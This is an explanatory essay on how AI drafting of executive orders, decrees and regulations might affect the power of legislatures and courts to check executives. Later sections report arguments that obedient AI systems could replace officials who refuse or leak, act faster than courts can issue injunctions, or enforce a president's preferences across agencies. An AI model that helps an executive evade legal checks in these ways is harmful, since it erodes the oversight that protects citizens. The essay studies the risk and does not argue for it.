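# AI-drafted executive action and the power of legislatures and courts to check it

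## Decrees, orders and regulations, and how courts and legislatures check them

Executive action means any binding text that a president, a prime minister or a government agency issues without passing a new law, including decrees, executive orders, proclamations and regulations. Democracies allow it because legislatures are slow and cannot settle every technical detail. They also let legislatures and courts stop it, because a government that writes its own law is hard to hold to laws made by others. Governments have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for some of the drafting, and a model can produce in minutes a document that might take a team of lawyers days. Whether that changes who holds power depends a good deal on legal procedures unrelated to AI, which differ from one kind of executive action to the next.

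### The forms of executive action

The most powerful form is the decree-law, an executive decree with the force of a statute. Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (Italian Senate, 2023) allows the government to adopt one "in case of necessity and urgency". The government must send the decree to both houses of parliament the same day, and they have sixty days from publication to enact it. Spain has a similar instrument, which cannot be used for certain subjects. In practice, the urgency condition has been applied loosely. Luis Martín Rebollo, in *The Decree-Law*, writes that Spanish governments have used the device extensively and sometimes abused it, while the Constitutional Court, the only court that may review it, has generally been tolerant.

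A US president can issue executive orders, which are written directives to the executive branch, but not decree-laws. Kevin Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. Harry Truman relied in part on his position as commander in chief when he ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948. Most domestic orders rely on a statute instead.

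An official usually writes the first draft of an order. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy for the White House, circulates it to interested agencies, often through three drafts and three rounds of comments. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then checks its form and legality before the president signs it. Most of these steps are consultation and review, and the president can skip nearly all of them. The procedure comes from a 1962 order by John F. Kennedy, and ignoring it has no legal consequence. Richards cites a *New York Times* report that Donald Trump signed his first ban on travellers from certain countries, in 2017, with "little or no legal review".

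Proclamations differ from executive orders mainly in name. The important one here is the declaration of a national emergency, which makes available special powers in more than 100 statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, the president must specify which provisions he intends to use, but he doesn't need a vote in Congress first. Spain grades emergencies by severity and gives parliament a larger role in the more severe ones. According to the *Observatory on emergency situations* from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, the Spanish government can proclaim a "state of alarm" alone for up to fifteen days. The lower house must authorize a "state of emergency" beforehand, and only an absolute majority of that house can declare a "state of siege", meaning martial law.

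Regulations are the slowest form to issue. An agency issues a regulation, or rule, under powers a statute gives it, and a valid one binds people and courts just as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the US procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal basis, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), reviews them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and responses. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. For significant rules, a White House office called OIRA reviews both the proposal and the final text. An ordinary rule therefore takes at least two months to go from proposal to effect, plus the time needed for drafting, review and reading the comments.

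Guidance documents and rules on military or foreign affairs need no notice and comment, and an agency may also go straight to a final rule where the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The requirements do not apply to the president at all, because the Supreme Court has held that the statute that sets them, the Administrative Procedure Act, does not allow direct review of his actions. But an executive order often achieves little until an agency carries it out. If that means making or repealing a rule, the agency normally has to go through notice and comment, and opponents can use the act to challenge the agency's action, though not the order itself.

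### What a legislature can do

Where the law requires ratification, a legislature can withhold it without drafting anything or finding the votes for an alternative.

Otherwise the legislature has to repeal the measure, and in the United States this means passing a law that the president can veto. Richards points out that a president who agrees that an order should go can revoke it himself, so Congress needs a statute mainly when he disagrees, and then it presumably needs two thirds of each house to override his veto. He cites a 2006 study which found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. This is only weak evidence that repeal is difficult, since many orders are routine and Congress had no reason to change them.

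National emergencies are a clearer test, because Congress gave itself a fast procedure for ending them. A committee has fifteen days to report a resolution, the full chamber votes within three more, and the other chamber follows the same timetable, so in theory both houses could finish in 36 days if they agreed on the wording. The original act let them end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency in the act's history, of which one had become law. It also found that Congress does not routinely hold the six-monthly reviews that the act provides for. On 11 February 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026) to end an emergency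 that Trump had declared more than a year earlier, on 1 February 2025.

Congress can also leave an order in place but forbid spending on it, as it did year after year with a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for in a 1943 order. It can likewise bar an agency from spending money to write or enforce a rule. The Congressional Review Act also offers fast-track procedures for overturning a rule, though this again requires a joint resolution.

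Legislatures can also investigate. Italian committees of inquiry have the same investigative powers as the judiciary, and US committees hold hearings and demand information. An inquiry can't stop an executive action by itself, but it can supply facts to people who might stop it.

### What a court can do

A US court has to wait for somebody to sue, and the plaintiff must have standing, which roughly means a concrete injury of their own. The judges then ask whether the executive had the power it used. The usual framework for presidents comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's order to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion ties the president's power to what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and at its "lowest ebb"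 when the president defies the will of Congress. Jackson called the area in between, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, a "zone of twilight".

Congress's silence in that zone can count in the president's favour. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a presidential power to set aside public land that no specific statute conferred, partly because presidents had made at least 252 such orders by 1910 and Congress had never objected. Richards notes that courts find this sort of acquiescence fairly rarely. But a legislature that fails to respond to a long run of orders may weaken its legal case against them as well as lose time.

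Most disputes are about the wording of a statute. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a later version of Trump's travel ban because immigration law lets the president decide whose entry to suspend, for how long and on what conditions. In 2026 it rejected his emergency tariffs because a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. With regulations, a court can also review the procedure, and can annul a rule if it is arbitrary or if the agency skipped a required step. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* (2023) reports that the first Trump administration lost nearly 80 percent of the time on administrative law matters, largely because it disregarded basic legal process.

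A final judgment can take more than a year, so what happens in the meantime matters a great deal. A court can halt a measure while its legality is in dispute by issuing an injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act. Trump signed an order restricting birthright citizenship on 20 January 2025. Opponents sued immediately, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the order within days, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*, published at the time. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional on 30 June 2026, more than seventeen months after Trump signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026).

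In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may not block a policy for everyone in the country if a narrower injunction would give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains that the ruling left other broad remedies open, including class actions and the annulment of agency rules.

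### The default

How well legislatures and courts can check an executive action depends largely on the default chosen for what happens to it if they do nothing.

In Brazil, Congress must approve a provisional measure, the country's form of decree-law, within 120 days, or it lapses and the government cannot reissue it, according to The Brazilian Report. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government issued one on 11 June 2025 to raise taxes on financial investments and sports betting, and it took effect at once. On 8 October the lower house took the measure off its agenda, as BDO's *Brazil financial and betting tax plans withdrawn* records, and it expired without a vote on the taxes themselves. Two weeks later, the finance minister was still working out how to close the gap in the next year's budget, according to Reuters' *Brazil to decide on 2026 budget fix on Tuesday, says finance minister*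 (2025).

Trump's emergency tariffs had the opposite default. He announced the first of them on 1 February 2025 and a much wider set on 2 April. Lower courts ruled that the emergency statute did not authorize them but paused their own rulings during the appeal. The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case on 20 February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) recounts. The longer such a measure runs, the more likely it is to cause changes that are very hard or impossible to undo by the time a court or legislature acts against it.

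| Measure | Who must act first | Rough time | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian decree-law | Parliament, to keep it | 60 days | Lapses, as if it had never applied |
| Brazilian provisional measure | Congress, to keep it | 120 days | Lapses |
| Spanish state of alarm | Lower house, to extend it | 15 days | Lapses |
| US executive order | A plaintiff, or Congress against a likely veto | Days for a temporary block, often a year or more for a final ruling | Stands, even after the president leaves office |
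| US national emergency | Congress, against a likely veto | About five weeks on the fast track, far longer in practice | Stands if the president renews it each year |
| US regulation | The agency, by proposing it; after that a plaintiff or Congress | Two months or more before it takes effect | Stands |

A default that favours the legislature does not fully protect people, because a decree-law binds them from the start and a government may get what it wants within sixty days. A country's default can also change. Steven Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, described a proposal to reverse the American default so that an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it, but Congress did not enact the proposal.

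### Executive aggrandizement and the question of AI drafting

All of this assumes that the checks stay intact. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines executive aggrandizement as elected executives weakening the checks on their power one by one, through legal channels, so that opponents find it harder to challenge them. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Aggrandizement is slower and replaces nobody, and each step is backed by a vote or a lawful decree. One of Bermeo's examples is Rafael Correa of Ecuador, who persuaded a newly elected constitutional assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its work.

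Ordinary vigorous government can superficially resemble executive aggrandizement. Brookings concedes that an expansion of presidential authority is not always a problem. A workable test, following Bermeo, is whether a measure weakens the bodies that could block the next one. Truman's order on the armed forces was bold but did not weaken those bodies. The emergency tariffs were an enormous claim of power, yet they left the Supreme Court able to strike them down. By the same test, a thousand machine-written orders on fishing quotas would not be aggrandizement unless their number left courts and legislators unable to deal with anything else.

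People disagree about whether legislatures and courts would be less able to check executive action if AI made it almost effortless to draft. Some argue that they would, because a government that issues competent orders faster than anyone can review them will get more of them through, or will have changed the situation before a court rules. Others argue that drafting capacity was never the constraint, and that the strength of the checks depends on who controls the legislature, whether there is an emergency and how independent the courts are. Some people would welcome the speed, because they think slow government does harm of its own and elected leaders should be able to carry out what they promised.

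## The case that AI drafting will strengthen executives against their checks

People who expect AI drafting to strengthen executives can start from William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003), which argues that presidents often don't need to persuade anyone because they can change policy themselves and leave everyone else to respond. Howell was replying to Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that a president has little formal power and gets results by persuading other people. Most American political scientists had followed Neustadt for decades.

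### Acting first

Howell points to two advantages. The president moves first, so Congress and the courts face a policy already in force. He also acts alone, so he doesn't have to assemble a majority or wait for a committee chair. His order stands unless somebody overturns it, and a hostile Congress usually needs two thirds of both chambers to do that. Bill Clinton used these advantages repeatedly against a Republican Congress. In the summer of 1998 the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill, and within days Clinton limited smoking in buildings that the executive branch owned or leased. After Congress defeated his health care plan, he issued directives that set up a patient's bill of rights. He changed much less than the bills would have, but he didn't need Congress to vote for the changes.

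*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) had already set out the logic in a simple model. Policies lie along a line, and each politician prefers policies closer to their own position. In an invented example, the members of a one-chamber Congress are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the president wants 90, and the current policy is 30. If only Congress can change the policy, it picks 50, the position of its middle member, and the president signs because he prefers 50 to 30. If the president can act alone, he moves the policy to 67 instead. Most members would like to bring it back to 50, but the third of them who sit above 67 will uphold his veto. He can't go further than 67 without being overridden. If he chose 90, for example, more than two thirds of the members would prefer 50 and would override his veto.

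Moe and Howell think the model understates the president's power, since it assumes that Congress responds whenever enough members want it to. In practice, a reversal has to get through committees and both chambers, and its sponsors must convince busy members that it deserves more attention than hundreds of other issues. Members also tend to judge an order by what it does for their constituents, and those who like the policy rarely mind that the president made it without them. Even a reversal that passes will probably fail, since the president can veto it and Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes. Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, argues that some members may willingly give up authority to the president to head off attacks from voters or interest groups.

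None of this work is about AI, and the model covers a single policy and ignores limits on time. A language model makes an order much less work to write but does not by itself shorten the process of passing a bill to reverse it. Suppose Congress has time for five reversals a year. A president who issues 20 orders has to take the threat of reversal seriously for each of them, but one who issues 500 can expect to keep nearly all of them, even if Congress dislikes every one.

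AI might also help presidents find legal authority. Moe and Howell argue that the growing number of statutes helps presidents, because the laws overlap and conflict, and whoever executes them has to decide how they fit together. A model that can search the entire U.S. Code for a phrase to support an order should make that discretion easier to exploit.

The same theory implies limits that AI drafting would not remove. Congress must approve any new money a program needs, a power Moe and Howell call a "trump card", although many orders only change how agencies apply existing law and need none. They also warn that a president who goes "too far or too fast" risks a reversal and creates opposition that can threaten the rest of his agenda. If that fear was the main reason past presidents held back, easier drafting will not lead to many more orders. Howell counts 10,203 executive orders between 1920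 and 1998, or roughly 130 a year, and a shortage of lawyers seems unlikely to have kept the number that low.

### Speed and deliberation

A second argument suggests why executives might act more often, whoever is in office. William Scheuerman (2002), in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, draws on social theorists who think modern life has been speeding up for well over 150 years. They mean that technology improves faster, jobs and industries change within a generation, and people fit more into each day. Laws therefore go out of date sooner, and governments have to adapt them more often. According to Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, this upsets the separation of powers, because its designers meant the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to deliberate. His *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) compares the separation of powers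 to clockwork that acceleration disrupts.

Scheuerman thinks a legislature loses something if it tries to go faster. In traditional liberal theory, an elected legislature deserves its special place because it takes the time to hear a wide range of opinion. He quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". A parliament that passes laws in an afternoon might keep up with events, but it would lose much of the reason for having a parliament. Courts have a similar problem, since their slow procedures help make their decisions careful. The executive loses less by hurrying, because hardly anyone defends a president's power to issue orders on the ground that he deliberates slowly.

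Public deliberation, parliamentary oversight and judicial control all take time. *Welcome to high speed democracy*, an article in IPS Journal, argues that when time is short, a small group of ruling-party politicians ends up governing by fiat.

Scheuerman's account is difficult to test, because executive power grew over the same 150 years for other reasons too, including wars and the welfare state. Legislatures have also survived much acceleration already. In his account, the pressure comes from society, and the executive is the branch best able to respond. But an executive that can use AI to draft competent legal texts in minutes could create the pressure itself, and courts and legislatures would have to keep up with the government as well as with events.

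### A backlog in the courts

A short calculation shows how volume alone could overwhelm judges. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose that a government issues 20 executive actions a month, that a quarter of them are unlawful, and that courts take three months to block each unlawful one. Five unlawful actions then arrive every month and each lasts three months, so 15 are in force at any time. In general,

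$$N = \lambda \times W$$

where $N$ is the number of unlawful actions in force, $\lambda$ is the number that arrive each month, and $W$ is the number of months it takes to block one. Queueing theorists call this Little's law.

Now suppose that AI drafting raises output to 100 actions a month and the same share, 25, are unlawful. If the courts still needed only three months for each, 75 unlawful actions would be in force at any time. But if the courts could decide only 10 a month, the backlog would grow by 15 a month, or 180 a year. If judges took the cases in order, an action issued at the end of the first year would wait 18 months for a ruling, and one issued at the end of the second would wait three years.

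With these numbers, the critical level is 40 actions a month, since a quarter of 40 is the 10 that the courts can handle. Below that level, doubling the government's output roughly doubles the number of unlawful actions in force, which is bad, but the number then holds steady. Above it, the number keeps rising even if output stops growing. The real critical level would be lower, because opponents will also challenge some lawful actions, and those cases take up judges' time.

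The quality of the drafting matters too. If AI helped the government avoid legal mistakes and only a tenth of the 100 actions were unlawful, the courts could just keep pace. But AI might also give unlawful actions better legal arguments. If this lengthened the time needed to block each from three months to six, the original government, still issuing 20 actions a month, would have 30 unlawful ones in force instead of 15.

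The calculation treats every case as separate, but cases often share a legal question. The Supreme Court's ruling on the emergency tariffs disposed of all of them at once. If the 180 waiting actions depended on six legal claims, the courts would need six good test cases. A government could try to prevent this by giving each action a different legal basis or by rewording and reissuing a blocked measure, and both take little work with AI. Rewriting can work, as it did for Trump's travel ban.

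Judges can also take the most serious cases first, as one did with the birthright citizenship order. The number of unlawful actions in force is a poor measure of the harm they do, since a hundred and eighty unlawful orders about forms and filing deadlines might do less damage than one that let the government detain people without trial. The courts would have the most trouble with a large number of moderately harmful actions on unrelated legal grounds, because they could neither group the cases nor safely postpone any of them.

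A high volume of executive actions might make judges less willing to rule against a president, as well as taking up their time. Moe and Howell point out that courts rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. If the Supreme Court decided against a president on many issues, he might become less willing to enforce its other decisions, so they expect it to side with presidents most of the time. The rulings on tariffs and birthright citizenship show that the Court will still decide against a president on very important questions. They are weaker evidence of whether it would do so month after month on smaller ones.

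### Emergencies and action too fast to stop

Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department attorney, makes a much broader case. His October lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. AI-driven threats could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against every violator, when it now has to choose which violations to pursue. Personalized propaganda could drown out other voices. Secret military and intelligence systems could act too quickly for anyone to oversee. Finally, AI could give the president control over decisions throughout the executive branch. The arguments about emergencies and about control of the executive branch bear most directly on drafting.

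Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers stayed within bounds because emergencies used to end. AI could make the threat permanent by helping foreign attackers find weaknesses and automate their attacks. He imagines an attack on American infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes his constitutional authority, the emergency statute that Trump used for his tariffs, and the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry. The government starts monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one. Congress has no time to react, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer to the president on national security.

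The point about Congress is sound, since even its fast track for ending an emergency takes weeks. But a president can act faster than that without AI, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he closed every bank in the country in March 1933, an example Rozenshtein himself mentions. AI drafting could produce a full set of orders, findings and agency instructions under several statutes within hours. That is a modest gain, because a government can also prepare emergency texts in advance.

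His claim about judges looks weaker now than when he made it, though he did allow for exceptions, including the steel mills case. He cited the emergency tariffs as a current example of the powers he had in mind, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down. But by then the government had been collecting the tariffs for about a year, so his example still supports the worry about speed.

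O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI systems could make decisions and act on them with such speed and coordination that courts would have no chance to issue an injunction. An injunction is useful only if people learn of a measure some time before it harms them. If linked systems in several agencies cancelled ten thousand work permits and cut off the holders' benefits in one night, the harm would be done before a judge could intervene, and the people affected would have to seek a remedy afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues note that such remedies are harder to obtain, especially against the federal government, and may be completely inadequate.

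This danger comes from fast execution much more than from fast drafting. If a model writes an order in five minutes and an agency needs six weeks to carry it out, opponents still have six weeks to go to court. But if the agency's systems can carry it out at once, the drafting time makes little difference to the courts, provided that the government kept the text secret until then.

### The president's preferences in every agency

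Howell's theory explains how a president makes policy, but he accepts that presidents rely on officials to carry out their orders. Those officials can read an order selectively, ignore the parts they object to or mislead the White House about results. Truman's order to desegregate the armed forces took decades to achieve its aim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top officers, fiercely resisted Clinton's plan to lift the ban on gay people serving in the military. Howell writes that presidents still depend a great deal on persuasion to get their orders carried out.

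Rozenshtein thinks AI could change how much of the federal government a president can control. In his lecture, he recalls Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give instructions from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". The government has nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Other people decide the rest, often career officials who don't know what the president wants or don't agree with it.

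The solution Rozenshtein describes, and warns against, is a "cognitive proxy" for the president, a model the White House would train on his speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials throughout the government would have to check their memos, agendas and recommendations against it. From time to time, staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and use his reactions to correct it. The president could then have an "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labels without having thought about them. If agencies also used such a model to write their rules, the first drafts would already reflect the president's wishes, and his appointees would no longer have to search drafts by career staff for things he might dislike.

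In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein recorded in December 2025, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that a model could learn preferences as unstable as Trump's. He gave the example of a second American strike on a suspected drug boat from Venezuela, which a military commander ordered and Trump later said he would not have wanted. It is unclear whether a model trained on Trump's statements would have approved the strike. Rozenshtein agreed that AI would add least in such prominent cases, where the people around a president can usually work out what he wants. He expected it to matter more in obscure parts of the government where nobody is trying to work that out.

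Goldsmith also asked what would happen to the facts, unknown to the president, that officials bring up in discussion. He suggested that a president who valued expertise might prefer to have the model follow a trusted secretary of defense or a lower-ranking official. Rozenshtein accepted this and said it was an open question how much human deliberation the government needs. He settled on the smaller claim that the model doesn't have to represent the president perfectly, only follow his wishes better than current officials do. He argued that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would be a very big change. Goldsmith found this version much easier to defend, and it's the one worth taking seriously.

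There is little evidence yet for either version. In the lecture, Rozenshtein gave what he called a real example. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had asked federal employees to list their weekly accomplishments and then, he said, used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He was more careful with Goldsmith, explaining that he was relying on press reports, that he didn't know how far the team had got, and that DOGE had been largely a "shambles". Even if the AI had worked perfectly, sorting emails is much easier than deciding wetlands policy.

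### Officials who refuse, delay or leak

An executive that relies on people is also limited by their consciences and their fear of prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and that those who do break it may face charges under a later president. Some officials will also resist legal orders they find abhorrent. An AI system has none of these incentives, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to build obedient systems unless the law requires otherwise. AI systems also would not disclose what they had seen. The Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib came to light because people inside the government spoke up. If AI keeps secrets better than people do, officials may give it their most controversial work for that reason.

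AI drafting could strengthen executives against their checks quite early. As long as a president needs experts to write an order, several people learn about it before he signs it, and any of them can warn him, stall or call a reporter. With a capable model he may need only one trusted aide. Presidents can already bypass the experts, as Trump reportedly did with his first travel ban, but orders written this way tend to be badly drafted and lose in court. AI could supply the legal knowledge without involving the lawyers, which would make secretly drafted orders less likely to lose. The same applies to regulations, which need far more writing than orders do. The US Transportation Department has already planned to draft some of its rules with AI.

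However, an order drafted by AI still depends on inspectors, police officers and soldiers to carry it out, and they can refuse. AI companies also train their models to decline some requests, so a model might not draft the order. Rozenshtein answers that a government can use an open model such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot refuse.

Resistance by officials can also do harm. The armed forces were slow to desegregate, which kept Black servicemen in separate units after the president had ordered equal treatment. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that bureaucratic friction is a disputed safeguard, and they don't oppose government use of AI. They hypothesise that AI will favour the executive over the other branches if nobody adopts policies to prevent it. They argue that the executive has more tasks to give to AI than Congress or the courts do, and that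 it can act as a unit while Congress is divided by party.

### What today's AI can do

Rozenshtein said in his lecture that all five mechanisms were possible with the tools of 2025 or would be within a few years. The 2026 article makes the more cautious claim that many of these trends are achievable with existing systems. It separately discusses what would follow from "fully capable" agents, meaning AI systems that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert.

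| Step in the argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Write orders and legal reasons for them in minutes | Today's language models |
| Issue more unlawful actions than courts can decide | Today's models, a government willing to issue that many, and cases that judges can't group together |
| Score every asylum application by a standard the president sets | Today's models |
| Act before a court can issue an injunction | Today's tools where a computer system already controls the outcome, such as a payment or a permit |
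| Check every agency decision against the president's preferences | Agents that work reliably for days or weeks across many agencies, and officials able to install them |
| Replace most of the officials who might refuse or leak | Fully capable agents, which do not exist yet |

Part of this gap is closing quickly. Rozenshtein described to Goldsmith agents that could work for five to fifteen minutes at a time, and said his full scenario needed agents that could plan over days, weeks or months. A year later, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Goldsmith mainly doubted whether the US government was competent enough to build such a system in three to five years. Better models only partly address this doubt, because someone still has to connect the records of hundreds of agencies and get their staff to use the system. Rozenshtein conceded that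 a complete version could take a long time.

He thought that separate, repetitive decisions would come first, and gave asylum as his example. He said it would be easy to build a model that scores every application, and a president could then set it to reject or accept everyone. This would require hardly any drafting and no fully capable agents. It might also be harder to challenge than an executive order, because the change would be a setting in a computer system, and opponents might have to infer it from thousands of individual rejections.

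## The case that politics, not drafting speed, decides whether checks hold

Some scholars think checks on presidents fail mainly when legislators and judges don't want to use them, and doubt that lack of time is the cause. If they are right, a president whose party controls Congress could get his way without AI, and AI drafting would change little.

### Parties instead of branches

James Madison expected each branch to defend its own powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two law professors, rejected this account in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). They argue that members of Congress gain very little by defending Congress as an institution. Members want to win elections and pass policies, and they depend on their party for both. Most of the rivalry between the branches therefore disappears when one party holds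 the presidency and both chambers, and returns when control is divided.

A simple formula shows what this implies for AI drafting. Ignoring vetoes, the number of orders that Congress reverses in a year is

$$R = \min(C,\ s \times n)$$

where $C$ is the number it has time to reverse, $n$ is the number the president issues, and $s$ is the share it wants to reverse. Suppose again that Congress has time for five, and that the president issues 100. An opposition Congress that objects to 60 of them will run out of time after five. A Congress run by the president's own party might object to only two, and it has time for both. Giving it more time would achieve nothing. But if the president issued more than 250 orders a year, even 2 percent of them would be more than Congress could handle. Party loyalty raises the volume at which time starts to matter, perhaps by a lot, but there is still such a volume.

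Congress's recent inaction looks much more like unwillingness than lack of time. *Swept Away* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige's account of Trump's second-term orders, gives the example of money that Congress had appropriated and the administration froze or cancelled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found time to act, and by June 2025 it was conducting almost 40 investigations into whether the administration had broken the law. But Congress did so little that Rudalevige calls its unwillingness to defend its power over spending "astonishing".

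But it can be hard to tell whether a legislature is unwilling or unable to check the executive. Wald (2007), a retired federal appeals judge writing with a law professor, thought that Congress had let its way of working decay until it could not stand up to an overbearing president "even if it possesses the desire to do so". A faster executive would threaten such a Congress more than Levinson and Pildes's theory implies.

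Members of the same party also disagree. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson 2023) argues that theories built on competition between the two parties underestimate the fights within them. In July 2025 a Republican Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a White House proposal against state AI laws. The House's February 2026 resolution to end one of Trump's declared emergencies also needed Republican votes, because Republicans held the majority.

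### Weak laws and strong public opinion

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further, arguing that law hardly constrains the modern executive, whichever party controls Congress. Statutes give presidents wide discretion, and Congress tends to give them more in a crisis. According to Law & Liberty's review of the book, they think even the Administrative Procedure Act, which established notice and comment, has lasted only because it is so flexible. In their view, politics constrains presidents, through elections and public opinion. Vermeule (2011), in *Constitution in 2020: Caesars or Tudors*, borrows a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay, who wrote that England's Tudor monarchs faced feeble legal checks but could not push their subjects too far without provoking a revolt they would lose.

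If Posner and Vermeule are right that legal checks on the executive are already very weak, AI drafting can't do them much more harm. But they attribute that weakness partly to legislators and courts being "continually behind the pace of events", which is close to what people worried about speed believe. It's also unclear that public opinion would cope any better with volume. Voters learn about orders from journalists and political opponents, who can explain only a handful a week. A president who issued hundreds a month could hide an unpopular one among the rest.

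Vermeule was confident that the United States would not slide into authoritarianism. He relied on a finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 in 1995 dollars had ever done so. But by 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although its income was well above that threshold.

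The best reply to Posner and Vermeule came from Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq (2012) describes a White House meeting in September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. The subject was highly technical, the executive had nearly all the expertise, and officials thought they had days to prevent a depression. If Congress were ever going to be irrelevant, it should have been then. Yet the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, got down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation. Congress later stopped Barack Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by barring him from spending money to move the detainees.

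Huq concludes that law and politics work together. Political opponents have the motive to resist a president, and the law gives them something to withhold. Later events fit this view better than the claim that law is irrelevant. Trump's emergency tariffs ended because a court interpreted a statute against him while his party controlled both chambers of Congress.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

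Huq now blames the Supreme Court for much of the damage to American checks. In Gultasli's interview with him, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, he singles out the Court's 2024 decision giving presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution. He thinks it has led advisers and federal agents to act as if the law no longer applied to them either. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held that the president may remove almost any executive branch official. Huq says that prosecutors who could be dismissed have come under immense pressure to bring cases against people Trump regards as enemies, including the former FBI director James Comey.

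He also criticizes rulings that make it easier for parties to draw electoral districts in their own favour. Those rulings should worry Posner and Vermeule, since public opinion can't restrain a government very well if few seats are competitive.

The justices chose these doctrines after full argument, and nothing suggests they would have chosen differently with more time. But delay did matter in the immunity case, which shows that a slow court can fail to check a president even if he issues no orders. Prosecutors charged Trump in August 2023 with trying to overturn the 2020 election, the Court ruled eleven months later, and no trial had begun when he won the presidency again in November 2024.

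Huq thinks AI is shifting power towards the state because powerful central bodies have been the quickest to adopt it. But the uses he mentions are in criminal law, social control and national security, not drafting.

### How long it takes to prepare an order

Even a president who faces no resistance from Congress or the courts has to get officials to agree to an order and carry it out, and writing it may be the quickest part. In the most thorough research on this, the 2021 book *By Executive Order*, Rudalevige examined the files on more than 500 orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 that officials negotiated but no president issued. He found that the agencies supposedly under a president's command have a great deal of influence over what a president signs. More than 60 percent of orders start in the agencies, according to Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential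 Management*.

Bill Clinton's 1997 order on children's health shows how disagreement among agencies can slow an executive order. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed it in August 1996 and sent a draft to the Office of Management and Budget the following January. Some seventeen agencies and White House offices then became involved. All the agencies said they wanted to protect children from environmental hazards, but many objected to how the order would do it, and officials repeatedly revised the text to satisfy them. Clinton also asked for changes to "ease burden a bit" before issuing the order on 21 April. A language model could have written the January draft in minutes, but the agencies would still have disagreed about it.

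Clearance also stops some bad ideas early. In 1980 an aide to Jimmy Carter's domestic policy adviser asked for an executive order as soon as possible. A budget office lawyer told him that his draft "doesn't look, smell, or read like an executive order". When the aide called back and asked again, the lawyer told him to "dream up something to put in it". Today the aide could have a model invent the contents and write them in the proper form, so reviewers would have to work harder to notice that nobody had thought about the order.

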